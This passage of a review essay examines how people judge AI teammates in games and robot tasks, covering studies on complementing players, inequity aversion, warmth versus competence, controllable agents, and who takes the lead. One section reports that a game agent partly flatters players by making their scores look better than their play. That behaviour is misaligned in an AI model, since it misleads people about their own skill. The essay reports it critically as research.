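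Subtracting the player's usual reward probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In this kind of training, subtracting a number that depends only on the situation makes learning less noisy but doesn't change which actions it favours on average. Gao and colleagues also describe a filter that discards actions with no positive gain, and this filter may matter as much as the subtraction.

An experiment in the block-building game Minecraft shows that credit problems can also produce the opposite behaviour. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build a house when only the player knows the plan. Both receive the same reward for each correct block. With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because much of its reward depended on what the player did and its own early guesses were usually wrong.

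To fix this, they trained a network to predict the player's actions and the reward, and the assistant used these predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated player, the new assistant built 27% of the house. The player's building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% when the player worked alone. Human participants also needed fewer actions and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

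### The test with 30 players

Gao and colleagues then tested their agent with the 30 people they had surveyed. Half ranked in the top 1% of Honor of Kings players and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four AI teammates, either all Wukong or all the human-gain agent, without knowing which. The agent that followed players around won so rarely that the researchers left it out.

| Average result | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, human gain | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, human gain |
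| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in fights | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players did better on every personal goal with the human-gain agent and clearly preferred it, but they won fewer matches. The size of that drop is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches per agent in each group. If so, the top players won eight fewer matches and the others six fewer, differences that chance could easily produce. Some drop is still likely, because the human-gain agent also won slightly less often in simulations of 10,000 matches per agent.

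### Complementing or flattering the player

The human-gain agent seems partly to complement players, by doing useful work that would otherwise not get done, and partly to flatter them, by making their play look better than it was.

The players had chosen the goals themselves, so the agent was giving them what they had asked for. They earned $5 per match plus $2 for winning, yet they preferred the agent with which they won slightly less. One top player wrote that the agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do". In one match, it left a monster for the player, who collected the monster's resource. In a similar situation, Wukong competed for the monster and the player didn't get the resource.

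The MVP scores are less reassuring, because a player who used them to judge their own skill would probably get the wrong idea. The general players averaged 9.10 with the human-gain agent, higher than the top players' 8.86 with Wukong, but they won 30% of their matches, compared with 52% for the top players.

The ratings may also exaggerate how much people liked the help. The consent form told players that their AI teammates would assist with their individual goals, and one of the rating questions asked how well the agents had done so. Wukong was never trained to do this, so players may have rated it lower because they didn't get the help the form had led them to expect.

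Players' reaction to Bottom-Feeder suggests that people don't accept every kind of help with their own score. With 15 targets, players scored more with it than with any other agent because it left them so many points, but they could see it wasting its time. The human-gain agent gave up some things but otherwise played well, and its concessions were probably harder to notice in a busy match between two teams of five.

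To reduce the conflict between helping with a player's personal goals and winning, Gao and colleagues made the agent help with those goals only when its team's position is good enough, and concentrate on winning otherwise. In simulated matches, a stricter threshold for helping raised the win rate but reduced the player's personal results. Game designers could set the threshold to suit players, although the test with 30 people doesn't show which setting players would choose.

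### Companions in commercial games

Tencent has also built an AI companion for the commercial shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *F.A.C.U.L*. Players talk to the companion through a microphone and can divide the work by role, as in "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot". The companion then has to guess much less about what the player will do next, and the player can change the roles with another sentence.

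The companion can also suggest its own division of the work. When one player told it to loot a body, it refused and said, "It's all yours, I'll cover you." The player got the valuable items, and the companion took the job of keeping watch.

Wei and colleagues asked 24 regular players to compare this talking companion with random human teammates, an AI teammate controlled from a menu of commands, and playing alone. For enjoyment, players favoured the companion and human teammates, and they overwhelmingly chose the companion for casual play. However, the researchers had selected people who already had experience with the companion, which may have biased the results in its favour. The study also tested the companion as a whole, so it can't show whether players liked the division of roles or just being able to speak.

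*What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026) varied the division of work more directly, using a virtual-reality puzzle game the researchers built. The player pushes coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. Each of the 24 participants tried the game alone, with a companion that moved stones on command, with one that discussed a plan and then shared the work, and with one that solved the whole puzzle.

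The companion that solved everything produced the lowest workload but also reduced challenge, autonomy, immersion and enjoyment. It didn't complement the player, because it left them nothing to do. People play the game to push the stones, so a companion that aims only to save them effort will take away the work they want to do.

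## Unequal scores and mismatched ability

An agent can leave a person plenty to do and still score far more than they do because it decides faster. Players of the interception game can easily see this gap because the screen shows both players' points. Mayer and colleagues found that people tended to choose agents whose scores were close to their own, which they attribute to inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes whether one is behind or ahead. They also infer that an AI teammate's abilities should be comparable to the person's. That inference is shaky, because an agent can match a person's score either by being equally skilled or by being much more skilled and leaving points uncollected.

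### The Fehr-Schmidt model

The standard model of inequity aversion comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt proposed it in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), partly to explain why people in experiments sometimes turn down money. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would accept any positive amount, but real players often reject low offers, and hardly anyone offers less than a fifth.

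For two players, the model gives a person this utility:

$$U = x - \alpha\max(y - x,\,0) - \beta\max(x - y,\,0)$$

Here $x$ is the person's own payoff and $y$ is the other player's. The person loses $\alpha$ units of utility for each unit they are behind and $\beta$ for each unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that $\alpha$ is at least as large as $\beta$, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Someone with a $\beta$ of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar, which seems very implausible.

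The model explains the rejected offers. If the first player offers a share $s$ of the sum, less than half, accepting it leaves the second player behind by $1 - 2s$. Their utility is then $s - \alpha(1 - 2s)$, while rejecting the offer gives them 0, so they will reject any share below $\alpha/(1 + 2\alpha)$. That is a quarter of the sum if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a third if $\alpha$ is 1.

Suppose a person and a partner share 100 points. The last two columns show the utilities of two people who both have an $\alpha$ of 0.8 but differ in $\beta$.

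| Person / partner | Utility | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 / 60 | 40 − 20α | 24 | 24 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 − 20β | 54 | 48 |

The person with the lower $\beta$ dislikes being ahead but still prefers the 60/40 split, because the extra 10 points outweigh the discomfort. A person prefers an equal split only if 60 − 20β is less than 50, so $\beta$ must exceed 1/2. The same threshold applies to a lead of any size if the total is fixed, because each point that moves from the partner to the person adds 1 to the person's payoff and 2 to their lead, which changes their utility by $1 - 2\beta$.

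To detect a dislike of being behind, a test has to hold the person's own points fixed, for example by comparing 50/50 with 50/70. The 40/60 split can't reveal inequity aversion, because a completely selfish person would also prefer 50 points to 40. Between 50/50 and 50/70, a selfish person would be indifferent, and a person who cared only about the team score would prefer 50/70 because it totals 120 points instead of 100. Only a person with a positive $\alpha$, who disliked being behind enough to give up the extra team points, would prefer 50/50. People face roughly this choice when their AI teammate is very fast.

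### The score gap in the interception game

Mayer and colleagues included the absolute difference between the person's score and the agent's in their regression on the game logs. Its weight was −0.300 with a limit of 5 targets (Bayes factor 7) and −0.468 with a limit of 15 (Bayes factor 272). The evidence that people tend to avoid agents whose scores differ more from their own is moderate at the lower limit and strong at the higher one. The evidence for an effect of either score itself was inconclusive at both limits.

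The size of the effect depends on what one unit of score gap is, but Mayer and colleagues list the weights without a unit. The uncertainty of the weights suggests that one unit is probably about one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between the gaps a person had with their two agents. With 287 choices, the weight of a predictor measured in standard deviations should have an uncertainty of at least about 0.12. For the score gap, the uncertainty is 0.17 with 5 targets and 0.15 with 15. It would be around 1 if the researchers had entered the gap as a share of the available points, where agents might typically differ by 0.1, and close to zero if they had entered it in single points.

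On that reading, a gap one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of being chosen by $e^{-0.300}$, or 0.74, with 5 targets and by $e^{-0.468}$, or 0.63, with 15. If two agents were otherwise evenly matched, people would choose the one with the larger gap 43% of the time with 5 targets and 39% of the time with 15. Plausible values for these percentages run from 32% to 45% with 15 targets and extend to no effect with 5. The gap therefore seems to influence people's choices without deciding them, and with 5 targets, steals had a much larger weight than the gap.

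Mayer and colleagues also conclude that people dislike falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Their regression can't support this, because it uses the absolute score gap, which is the same for 40/60 and 60/40. They infer the asymmetry from a plot of average scores, coloured by how often people chose each agent. The plot has only ten points, one for each of five agents at each of two target limits, and the agents differ in much more than their scores. A regression with separate terms for the person's shortfall and lead, like $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the Fehr-Schmidt model, would test the claim directly with the existing data.

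The score gap is also hard to interpret. When the agent finishes ahead, the absolute gap is the agent's score minus the person's, so people who want more points for themselves and fewer for the agent would make the same choices as people who want equal scores. The Ignorant agent also had the largest lead over the person at both limits, so some of the weight on the score gap may come from people disliking that agent for other reasons.

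### Unequal contributions with equal pay

Fehr and Schmidt defined their model for payoffs in money. In the first interception experiment, each participant got $5 and the agent got nothing, regardless of score. Taken literally, the model predicts that people won't care which agent they play with, because the choice doesn't change either payoff. In the second experiment, the bonus depended on the team's total score, so the model would at most predict that people choose the agent with the higher team score.

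The two players differed in how many points each contributed to a shared total. People may well want to contribute equally, but Fehr and Schmidt modelled a preference about payoffs. The difference matters for design because a team can fix unequal payoffs afterwards by sharing out the reward, but it can't fix unequal contributions once the agent has intercepted the targets.

It is also less obvious what counts as equal. Fehr and Schmidt treat an even split as the natural benchmark in a laboratory because the participants arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. A person and a program that can pick its next target almost instantly don't start as equals. Some people might consider it fair for the program to collect more.

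Another interpretation, from Mayer and colleagues, is that people want to contribute meaningfully to the team. People who want this should be happy to outscore their teammate, because they care about their own part in the result. The evidence is mixed. People's own scores didn't clearly predict their choices, and when there were 15 targets, Bottom-Feeder was unpopular even though people scored highest with it. But its unpopularity doesn't rule out this interpretation, because people can score a lot and still be annoyed that their teammate isn't making a serious effort.

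Other people may enjoy being ahead for its own sake. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, with a $\beta$ below zero, but leave them out of the model because they would have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments it covers. Mayer and colleagues similarly suggest that people may want to lead the team. But if this were the usual motive, Bottom-Feeder should have been popular when there were 15 targets, because it collected very little itself.

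The score gap may also be a proxy for obstruction. When Ignorant takes a target that the person is chasing, the gap widens and the person has wasted their time, so they might resent the interference without caring about the score. Obstruction probably isn't the whole explanation. With 15 targets, the players seldom needed the same one and the evidence on steals was inconclusive, but the evidence on the score gap was much stronger than with 5 targets.

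People may also care how the gap came about. Fehr and Schmidt chose not to model intentions explicitly, and contrast their approach with Rabin's 1993 model, in which people are kind to those who treat them fairly and want to punish those who hurt them. An agent that gets 20 points ahead by taking a person's targets might be much less popular than one that gains the same lead on the other side of the arena.

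A study could separate these explanations by running the same agents with the individual scores hidden. If people stopped favouring agents that scored close to them, the preference probably came from comparing the scores on the screen. If they still favoured them, it more likely came from something that happened in the arena.

Mayer and colleagues connect their result to a 2018 paper by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in which inequity aversion enabled groups of artificial agents to keep cooperating in social dilemmas, where each agent can gain by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The paper gives good reason to think that a dislike of inequality can be useful to a group, but it has no bearing on whether people feel that dislike towards a machine working for the same score as they are.

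### Fairness in human-robot teams

Chang, Pope and colleagues (2020) asked people about fairness more directly in *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*. They had 30 people share a physical task with a robot, and varied the robot's fluency (how well it coordinated its actions with the person's) and effort (whether it took on the jobs that needed the most time). Participants rated the robot as significantly fairer when it made an effort.

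In that experiment, people thought it was fair for the machine to do more of the tedious work. In the interception game, players tended to avoid agents that collected many more points than they did. Both results make sense if people see some work as a burden and other work as an opportunity. Intercepting valuable targets is the enjoyable part of the game, so an agent that does a lot of it isn't relieving its teammate of tedious work.

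Chang, Pope and colleagues also proposed several measures of fairness. One compares how much work each teammate does. Another, equality of capability, compares how much of the work they are good at each of them gets to do. A follow-up, Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021), in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, extended this second measure to two people working with one robot:

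$$E_c = \frac{\text{tasks person 1 did that suit them}}{\text{all tasks that suit person 1}} - \frac{\text{tasks person 2 did that suit them}}{\text{all tasks that suit person 2}}$$

An $E_c$ of 0 is balanced, and values near 1 or −1 are very unbalanced. For example, if one person is best at moving boxes and moves two of the six, and the other is best at cutting flowers and cuts five of the six bunches, $E_c$ is 2/6 − 5/6, or −0.5.

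The researchers tested the measure on 95 people, who each watched a one-minute animation of a team setting up a restaurant. Chris was best at moving boxes, Pat was best at cutting flowers, and the robot did everything equally well. All three did the same amount of work in every version, completing six tasks each, but in some versions the robot moved so many boxes that Chris had to spend more time on other jobs. The versions also differed in whether the robot split its time equally between Chris and Pat or worked only alongside Chris.

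The measures of capability and time both matched how fair viewers thought the team was. Viewers also had trouble separating the two. When asked only whether the robot had divided its time fairly, they considered whether team members had got to do the jobs those members were good at. Viewers generally agreed that doing equal amounts of work is fair, but this wasn't enough to make the whole arrangement seem fair. An equal score in the interception game could hide a similar problem if, for instance, the agent had left the person only the hardest targets to reach.

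These participants judged a team they didn't belong to, which may matter. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) cites research in which the effect of a fair or unfair division of tasks depended on whether people saw it from the inside or outside. The animation also tested fairness between two humans. Chang and colleagues chose this comparison because they expect people in larger teams to compare themselves more with other people, whose abilities are closer to their own, than with the robot. If they are right, participants in the interception game may have compared themselves with the agent partly because there was nobody else. A score gap with an AI might bother people less in a team with several humans.

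In other experiments, a machine divided the work between people. In one that Chang and colleagues describe, a robot handed out blocks to people building a tall tower, and they were less satisfied with their team's relationships when it distributed the blocks unequally. In another, a robot chose which of two people would play Tetris, and the weaker players trusted it more when it gave them more chances to play.

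However, equal treatment can lower the score. In *AI in Tetris Game Alters Player Perception and Performance*, Bowyer describes a Cornell University study in which equal turns led to a worse average score than unequal ones. Claure, one of the researchers, explained that a team does better when a strong player gets most of the blocks, and that this player also improves with the extra practice. This conflict was smaller in the interception game, where Omit was far more popular than Ignorant and lowered the team score very little.

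### Slowing the agent down

Mayer and colleagues advise that an AI's capabilities should be comparable to the user's, which is an argument for capability matching, or adjusting an agent's speed or skill to its human partner. The interception scores can't establish this, because none of the five agents was a less skilled player in the ordinary sense. Bottom-Feeder navigates to targets as well as Ignorant does but scores less because it goes for the low-value ones. If people like equal scores, a designer can provide them with a very capable agent that leaves high-value targets to its partner.

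Delay, which pauses to match the person's pace, comes closest to a test of matched ability. With 5 targets, people scored more with Delay than with Omit, but the team scored less, so the agent's own score must have been lower. The pause therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between the two scores, unless people overtook Delay by a wide margin.

People still preferred Omit. Only 23% chose Delay over it with 5 targets, and 35% did with 15. Each comparison had about 29 people, so these percentages represent roughly 7 and 10 people. The result with 5 targets is very unlikely to be chance (p of about 0.01), but the result with 15 could be. If people mainly wanted equal scores, more of them should have chosen Delay than Omit when targets were scarce.

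There are several possible reasons why it didn't. The pause loses the team points. The person may also see their partner doing nothing while a valuable target leaves the arena. And Delay matches the person only in how long they take to get started, since it still plans as well as Omit. So the experiment gives a good reason not to slow an agent down by making it wait, but it doesn't show how people would react to an agent that planned about as well as they do.

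*Beyond Partner Diversity* removed the machine's speed advantage in a different way: the game advanced only when every person and every agent had chosen an action, so nobody had to watch an idle teammate. This works well in games that can stop between moves, but it wouldn't suit a game with constantly moving targets. The rule applied to all the agents, so participants had no faster version for comparison, and their ratings of work balance can't show whether they liked the change.

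Chess would suit a test of matched skill because players already have numerical ratings. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, 21 members of a chess club played hand-and-brain, a version in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses which piece of that type to move and where. Their AI partner was Maia, set to a rating of 1500, and the researchers did not tell participants the program's name or level. They recorded each player's rating and asked about trust and team dynamics after the game. But every participant had a partner of the same strength, so the study could not test whether players prefer a partner closer to their own level. Repeating it with two or three partner strengths would answer that question.

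A study of Hanabi also gives some reason to doubt that people want a weaker partner. Siu and colleagues found that an agent's ability to team with other AIs predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did, so people may prefer partners with at least some kinds of skill.

### Warmth and competence in Coins

The main evidence that people might dislike a competent partner comes from McKee and colleagues, who ran three studies with 501 participants in total. They used Coins, a game in which two players walk around a small room and pick up coins. Each player has a colour, and every coin matches one player's colour.

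In Coins, a player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take one coin of their own colour, each gains 1 point, whereas if both take one of the other's, each ends up with −1. The game therefore mixes cooperation and conflict, because each player can always gain by grabbing the nearest coin, but the pair does best if they leave each other's coins alone. The interception game has no such conflict built in, because a target counts for the team whoever intercepts it.

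The researchers trained four agents by self-play and varied two settings. To make an agent seem warm or cold, they changed its social value orientation, an angle that sets the balance it aims for between its own reward and its partner's. At 0°, the agent is selfish and seeks only its own reward. At 45°, it is prosocial and aims for an even balance, so the warm agents had something like inequity aversion of their own. The selfish agents learned to collect coins quickly but never learned to leave the partner's coins alone. The prosocial agents learned to leave them alone but collected fewer coins overall.

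To make an agent seem less competent, the researchers gave it a "trembling hand", which replaced half of the actions it chose and made its movements erratic. The steady agents carried out every action as chosen. As intended, participants rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and the steady agents as more competent than the trembling ones.

In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds and earned 10 cents per point. After each round, they rated the agent's warmth and competence. After every two rounds, they reported which of the last two agents they preferred and how strongly, so each person compared all six pairs. The second study repeated this with 99 new people and added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In the third, the revealed-preference experiment, 301 people decided after one round whether to keep the same agent or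 play alone.

The table shows how the odds of preferring an agent changed when people rated it one unit higher. A value above 1 means the odds rose, and a value below 1 means they fell.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people reported or chose | Preferred agent | Preferred agent | Same agent or alone |
| Odds ratio for warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | No significant effect (p = 0.88) |

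Warmth had a large effect on which agent people preferred in all three studies. The effect of competence was smaller and, to the researchers' surprise, negative in the first two. If two agents seemed equally warm and people were otherwise evenly split between them, a one-unit advantage in competence would reduce the preference for the more competent agent from 50% to about 44% in the first study and 45% in the second.

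People's ratings also predicted their preferences better than their own scores did. In the first study, the ratings accounted for about 44% of the variation in preference and the person's score for 36%. In the third, the figures were 24% and 10%. In the first two studies, though, people still tended to prefer agents they had scored more with.

The negative effect of competence makes more sense given that a competent selfish agent in this game takes the person's coins efficiently. Participants preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones, and of the two selfish agents, they preferred the one with the trembling hand. The average bonus in the first study was $7.43, or about six points per round, so each coin the agent stole took away about a third of what the person typically earned in a round. The second study removed these losses, but the person still could not collect coins that the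 agent had already taken.

This can't be the full explanation, because the effect of competence remained when McKee and colleagues controlled for the person's score. A skilled rival may be unpleasant in ways that the score doesn't capture. One participant said of an aggressive, selfish agent that it "almost felt like he was taunting me". But when people described the agents in their own words, they were slightly more positive about competent ones in the second and third studies, and competence made no clear difference in the first. This is evidence against a general dislike of competence.

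In the third study, people earned money for their points in the next round, so their choice had consequences. If people avoided competent agents, one might expect to see it here, but perceived competence had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that competence is irrelevant, because each participant made only one yes-or-no choice, whereas those in the earlier studies each made six graded comparisons. The third study could therefore more easily miss a small effect. It also asked people to choose between an agent and playing alone, and a person may prefer a clumsy agent to a skilled one yet be undecided between the skilled one and playing alone.

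These results are weak evidence against competence in a teammate when the game has a shared goal. A better interception player would hurt its partner's score only by accident or because it wasn't programmed to take the person into account. The evidence on perceived competence in the interception game was inconclusive.

In Coins, several participants felt guilty about how they had treated the generous agents, which suggests that people can feel uncomfortable about gaining at a machine's expense. One thought an agent was too nice and "tried not to take many points from them". Another felt bad about stealing coins from an erratic agent because it was easy. McKee and colleagues point out that this conflicts with a 2021 paper by Karpus and colleagues, who argued that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI.

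The discomfort resembles $\beta$ in the Fehr-Schmidt model, but it may be guilt about taking something that belonged to the other player. People might not mind a lead they had earned with their own coins. Despite the discomfort, participants still preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones. The selfish agents made some participants furious, and one wrote that they "felt anger and hatred towards this green character" and wanted to erase it from the game.

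## Deference, control and initiative

Unlike the coins in Coins, targets in the interception game have no owner, but clicking on one works like claiming it. People tended to dislike an agent that ignored their claims, and Mayer and colleagues describe this as a preference for agents that defer to the human.

An agent can defer by yielding a target that the person is already going for, by obeying settings that the person chose before the round, or by waiting for the person to take the lead. An agent that yields or obeys gives up something it would otherwise have done, while an agent that waits may have no plan to give up. The experiments provide much stronger support for yielding and obeying than for waiting. In several studies, people seemed content to let a machine take the initiative.

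### Yielding a target the person has claimed

Omit differs from Ignorant only in yielding, so comparing the two is the clearest test of how yielding affects preference. Among people who played with both, 82% preferred Omit when the limit was 5 targets and 71% when it was 15. The same group judged both times, and the percentages are consistent with 23 and 20 people out of 28. A difference of three people is too small to show that yielding matters less when there are more targets.

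It's less clear what people liked about the agent yielding. When it yields, the person gets the target's points, avoids a wasted trip and sees the agent turn away when they click. An agent that headed for the person's target but stopped just short of it would leave them the points without visibly turning away, but the experiment didn't include one.

Steals recorded in the game logs provide another test. In the regression by Mayer and colleagues, the weight on steals was −0.745 with 5 targets. The Bayes factor was about 8,100, the strongest result for any measure from the logs. If one unit is again roughly one standard deviation, people would choose the agent with one more unit of steals about 32% of the time (plausible range 25% to 41%) when the two agents were otherwise equal.

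With 15 targets, the weight was only −0.201, which corresponds to an estimate of 45%, with a plausible range of 36% to 50%. The Bayes factor of 2.5 is inconclusive, so people may or may not have minded steals when there were plenty of targets.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. With 15 targets, a player who loses one can usually find another nearby, while with 5 there may be nothing else worth chasing. Less competition for targets also means fewer steals, so there is less data for estimating their effect. And because a steal widens the score gap, the regression's estimate for the gap may include some of the annoyance caused by the steal.

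The count of steals is also a crude measure. If Omit takes a target that the person clicked and then abandoned, this could count as a steal, although few people would object to it.

### Training an agent that takes instructions

McDonald and Gonzalez let people choose which jobs an Overcooked agent should favour, which gave them broader control than clicking on one target. They trained the agent with a method they call Behavior Shaping.

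A game-playing agent normally learns to maximise one fixed reward. In Behavior Shaping, the reward also depends on adjustable weights, and the agent receives those weights as part of its input. In Overcooked, the agent's reward at each step amounts to this:

$$r = R + \omega_1 D + \omega_2 N + \omega_3 P$$

$R$ is 1 whenever either cook delivers a dish, whatever the weights. $D$ is 1 if the agent itself delivers a dish, $N$ is 1 if it puts an onion in a pot, and $P$ is 1 if it puts soup in a dish. Each is 0 otherwise. At the start of every practice game, the training program draws new weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single neural network therefore learns many ways of playing over 500 million training steps, and a person can then choose among them by setting the weights.

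In the experiments with people, "Encourage" sets a weight to 1, "Neutral" to 0 and "Discourage" to −1. Suppose a person encourages onions and discourages plating and delivery. If the agent plates and delivers a soup itself, it gets 1 for the delivery and loses 1 for each of the two discouraged actions, for a total of −1. If the person does both, the agent gets 1. The agent's best plan is to fill the pots and leave plating and delivery to the person.

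If all three weights are −1, an agent that makes a soup alone loses 3 for the onions and 2 for plating and delivery, and gains 1. The total is −4, so the agent does better by standing still. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded this combination from random assignment to avoid degenerate behaviour.

The settings change the agent's rewards but don't forbid any action. An agent can still do a discouraged job if it has learned that doing so brings enough reward later.

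McDonald and Gonzalez first checked that this training produced a competent partner. They had 59 people compare the agent with an ordinary self-play agent in 45-second rounds, twice in each of the five standard layouts. The controls were hidden and all the weights were set to 0, so the comparison tested only the training. Teams with the Behavior Shaping agent delivered significantly more dishes in four layouts, and most people preferred that agent in the same four.

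The exception was Forced Coordination, where only the cook on the agent's side of the counter can fill pots, plate soup and deliver it. The other cook just passes items across, so random weights did not change its behaviour, and the agent never trained with a varied partner.

### Choosing the settings and merely seeing them

In the larger experiment, the 116 participants played with three versions of the same agent. In the controllable version, they chose one setting for onions and another for plating and deliveries, and both applied for the whole round. In the fixed version, the program picked the settings at random and showed them to participants, who couldn't change them. The hidden version also used random settings but didn't show them. Comparing the fixed and hidden versions shows the effect of knowing the agent's settings, and comparing the controllable and fixed versions shows the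 effect of choosing them.

Participants rated the partner after every round on a 21-step scale. The table shows how many steps higher they rated each version than the hidden one, after adjusting for the score, the layout and the settings. The last row shows the effect of one more point of score on the rating.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed settings | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
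| Controllable settings | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One more point of score | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Seeing the partner's settings made it more predictable but not clearly more enjoyable, while choosing the settings made it both more predictable and more enjoyable. If one point is one dish, as in the first experiment, choosing the settings added about as much enjoyment as delivering one more dish per round.

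In a separate analysis of the two versions with visible settings, control barely raised ratings of predictability (by 0.01) but raised those of effectiveness by 0.94 and enjoyment by 0.83. People rated the partner they controlled as more effective than an equally productive one they didn't control. Perhaps they credited it for carrying out their plan, whether or not the plan was good.

Participants' choice of partner for the tenth round matched their ratings. McDonald and Gonzalez fitted a model to these choices, accounting for the settings and people's scores with each version. In every layout, the model predicted that a majority would choose the controllable partner. Some participants may still have expected to do better in that round because they had worked out which settings suited them.

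### When a partner strays from its settings

Participants also rated how well the partner had followed its visible settings. For each step higher on this scale, enjoyment rose by 0.57 for the fixed partner and 0.73 for the controllable one. For effectiveness, the increases were 0.55 and 0.73. Ratings of the controllable partner therefore fell about 30% more when it seemed to stray from its settings, which makes sense if people are more annoyed when a partner ignores their own choice than when it departs from a setting they didn't choose.

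The controllable partner's advantage in enjoyment was 0.83 at average adherence and shrank by 0.16 for each step below average. By these estimates, the advantage would disappear about five steps below average if both partners were equally disobedient. A designer whose controls don't work well could easily end up with a partner that people like no better than one without controls.

This assumes that straying caused the low ratings. Participants judged adherence themselves, and someone who had a frustrating round might rate the partner low on everything. The game logs would be a better measure because they record how often the agent did each job.

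### Predictable settings that score less

The settings people chose for the final round give some idea of what they wanted control for. In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, they favoured encouraging one job and discouraging the other, even though other combinations scored as well or better. In Counter Circuit, some encouraged onions and discouraged deliveries while others encouraged both, though neither combination scored best. In Forced Coordination, where the agent has to do all the cooking and serving, the vast majority sensibly encouraged everything.

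McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people will give up points for predictability. An agent that favours onions and avoids deliveries will mostly do one thing, so its partner can plan around it. This is plausible, but participants may not have known they were giving up points. The two settings have nine combinations, and each person had only three rounds per layout to try them. Someone who had found a workable division of labour might well have stuck with it, especially since every dish earned a bonus. People may also enjoy delivering dishes themselves, which they tended to do in the *CoGrid* study.

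A follow-up could show participants the average score for each combination before they choose. If they still picked a lower-scoring one, that would be much stronger evidence that people value predictability for its own sake.

### Who takes the lead

People who like having controls may not want to use them all the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, studied this with 52 participants in 13 groups of four. Each group had 20 minutes to clean a virtual apartment. One participant played a human and the other three played household robots, so the "robots" could talk and reason as well as people can.

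In interviews afterwards, many participants said they would rather assign the tasks themselves. One said, "The robot can offer suggestions, but it shouldn't make decisions for me." But in the recordings, most of those playing the human took full control at first and gradually handed it over as the robots completed tasks. Another participant explained that after a success, "I feel more comfortable letting it handle other things."

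Liu and colleagues also counted who led each conversation about coordinating the work. The robots led 5.3 per session on average and the human led 4.2, which they treat as a sign that people gave up more control than they said they wanted. However, each session had three robots, all played by participants, so each robot led only about 1.8 conversations on average, fewer than half as many as the human. All 52 participants were interviewed, and three-quarters of them had played robots, so most of those who said they wanted control were not the ones who gave it up.

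In five sessions, robots led more than two-thirds of the conversations, and all five groups finished cleaning. Four of the five groups that shared the lead more evenly also finished, but only one of the three that the human led did. This is suggestive, but with so few sessions it could be chance. A human might also have taken charge because the group was already struggling.

People may want control and still be willing to hand it over. One participant didn't care about the details "as long as I make the final decision". Someone like this could be happy to let a robot decide who wipes the table if they could overrule it.

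### When people accept a machine's authority

In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (2015), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had already found that a robot allocated tasks better than a human worker, whether it handled the whole process or only part of it, and that people preferred to cede control to it (p < 0.001 for each result). But people still valued human teammates more than robotic ones.

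Which part of the work a person gives up also matters. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people removed simulated damage from a surface with a tool held by a robot arm. The tool had to be steered over the damage and pressed down, and the researchers tested every way of dividing these two jobs between person and robot. When the robot did both, the person watched and pressed a button to stop it if it strayed. The table shows the median time, the mean usefulness rating, and median ratings of the person's autonomy and frustration.

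| Steering / pressing | Time | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | Autonomy (1 to 21) | Frustration (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person / person | 110 s | 0.18 | 20.5 | 24 |
| Person / robot | 113 s | 1.04 | 18.5 | 29 |
| Robot / person | 109 s | −0.01 | 6.5 | 66 |
| Robot / robot | 91 s | 0.66 | 4.5 | 10 |

People felt the least autonomy when the robot did everything, yet they rated that arrangement second for both usefulness and satisfaction. It was also the fastest and by far the least tiring. They least liked the arrangement in which the robot steered and they had to press, so they did hard work along a path the robot had chosen.

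People seem to object less to giving up control than to losing the interesting decision while keeping the effort. If they wanted as much control as possible, they would have ranked the supervised robot near the bottom. Mol and colleagues suggest that deciding where the tool goes feels like directing the task, whereas pressing feels like adjusting it. Choosing a target to click is a similar decision, which may help explain why people resent an agent that takes the target from them.

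These results may not carry over to games. Grinding away damage is a chore, and people may be glad to watch a robot do it. But players of the virtual-reality puzzle in Zhang and colleagues' study enjoyed themselves less when their companion solved everything. The robot trials were also short, and Mol and colleagues expect that people might be less willing to supervise after doing it for longer.

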